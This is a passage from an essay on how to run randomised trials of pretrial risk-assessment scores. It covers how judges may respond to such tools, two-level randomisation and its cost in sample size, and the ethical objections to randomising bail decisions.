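These calculations assume that what a judge sees in one case does not affect the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. In the Dane County trial, they point out, a single judge saw the score for even-numbered cases and not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score altogether, or start to guess it when it is absent. They describe three ways in which the design of a trial could change a judge's willingness to follow a tool:

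| Model | The judge follows the tool less when |
|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | Few cases come with a score |
| Capacity constraint | The tool rates many people as high risk |
| Low trust | The tool has often been wrong |

In the simplest version of the first model, a judge follows the tool only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides the score in half the cases will find no effect, although the tool would influence every disputed decision once the court adopted it fully. These models are hypotheses about judges drawn from psychology. Raji and Liu explored them in simulations with the Dane County data but have not shown that the judge there behaved this way.

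Under the second model, judges might give a debiased tool more attention simply because it flags fewer people. Researchers running the trial would then mistake the effect of fewer warnings for an effect of fairer scores, when a higher threshold on the original tool might have worked just as well. Setting both tools to flag the same overall share of defendants would remove this difference.

For spillovers in general, the standard answer is to randomise at two levels. Each judge would work with one tool for a period of months, and the share of cases that come with a score would vary from judge to judge. If judges respond more when they see more scores, the comparison would reveal it. The cost is a larger trial. Decisions by the same judge tend to resemble each other, so the required number of hearings grows by a factor of

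1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of hearings in each block and ρ is the correlation between decisions within a block. With 200 hearings per block and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial has to be three times as large. The 1,300 hearings become about 3,900 in each arm for group A alone, and more judges are needed as well. Few counties could manage this, so several would have to run the trial together.

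#### Objections to randomising

Some people will object that a court should not let chance influence anyone's liberty. A defendant jailed for a week because the hearing fell in the wrong month has a real grievance, and people in custody cannot freely consent to research. The main reply is that chance already plays a large part, since defendants do not choose whether they get a lenient or a strict judge. In the trial, a judge would still decide every case and could reject any recommendation.

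Using a tool that the researchers already believe is unfair is harder to justify. If they have good evidence that the original score overstates the risk posed by Native American defendants, assigning more of them to that score for the sake of comparison would be wrong. A trial is easier to justify in a county that already uses the tool, because it would reduce the number of defendants who face the original score. A county without a tool could instead compare the debiased version with ordinary hearings, although it would learn less about debiasing itself.

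Secrecy is another difficulty, because the statistical method works best if defendants don't know whether the judge has a score, but a defence lawyer needs to see any score that could keep a client in jail. The lawyer's access should take priority, even if it weakens the results. An independent board should review detention and rearrest by race while the trial is running and have the power to stop it. Before the first hearing, people from the communities with the most defendants should help decide what counts as harm.
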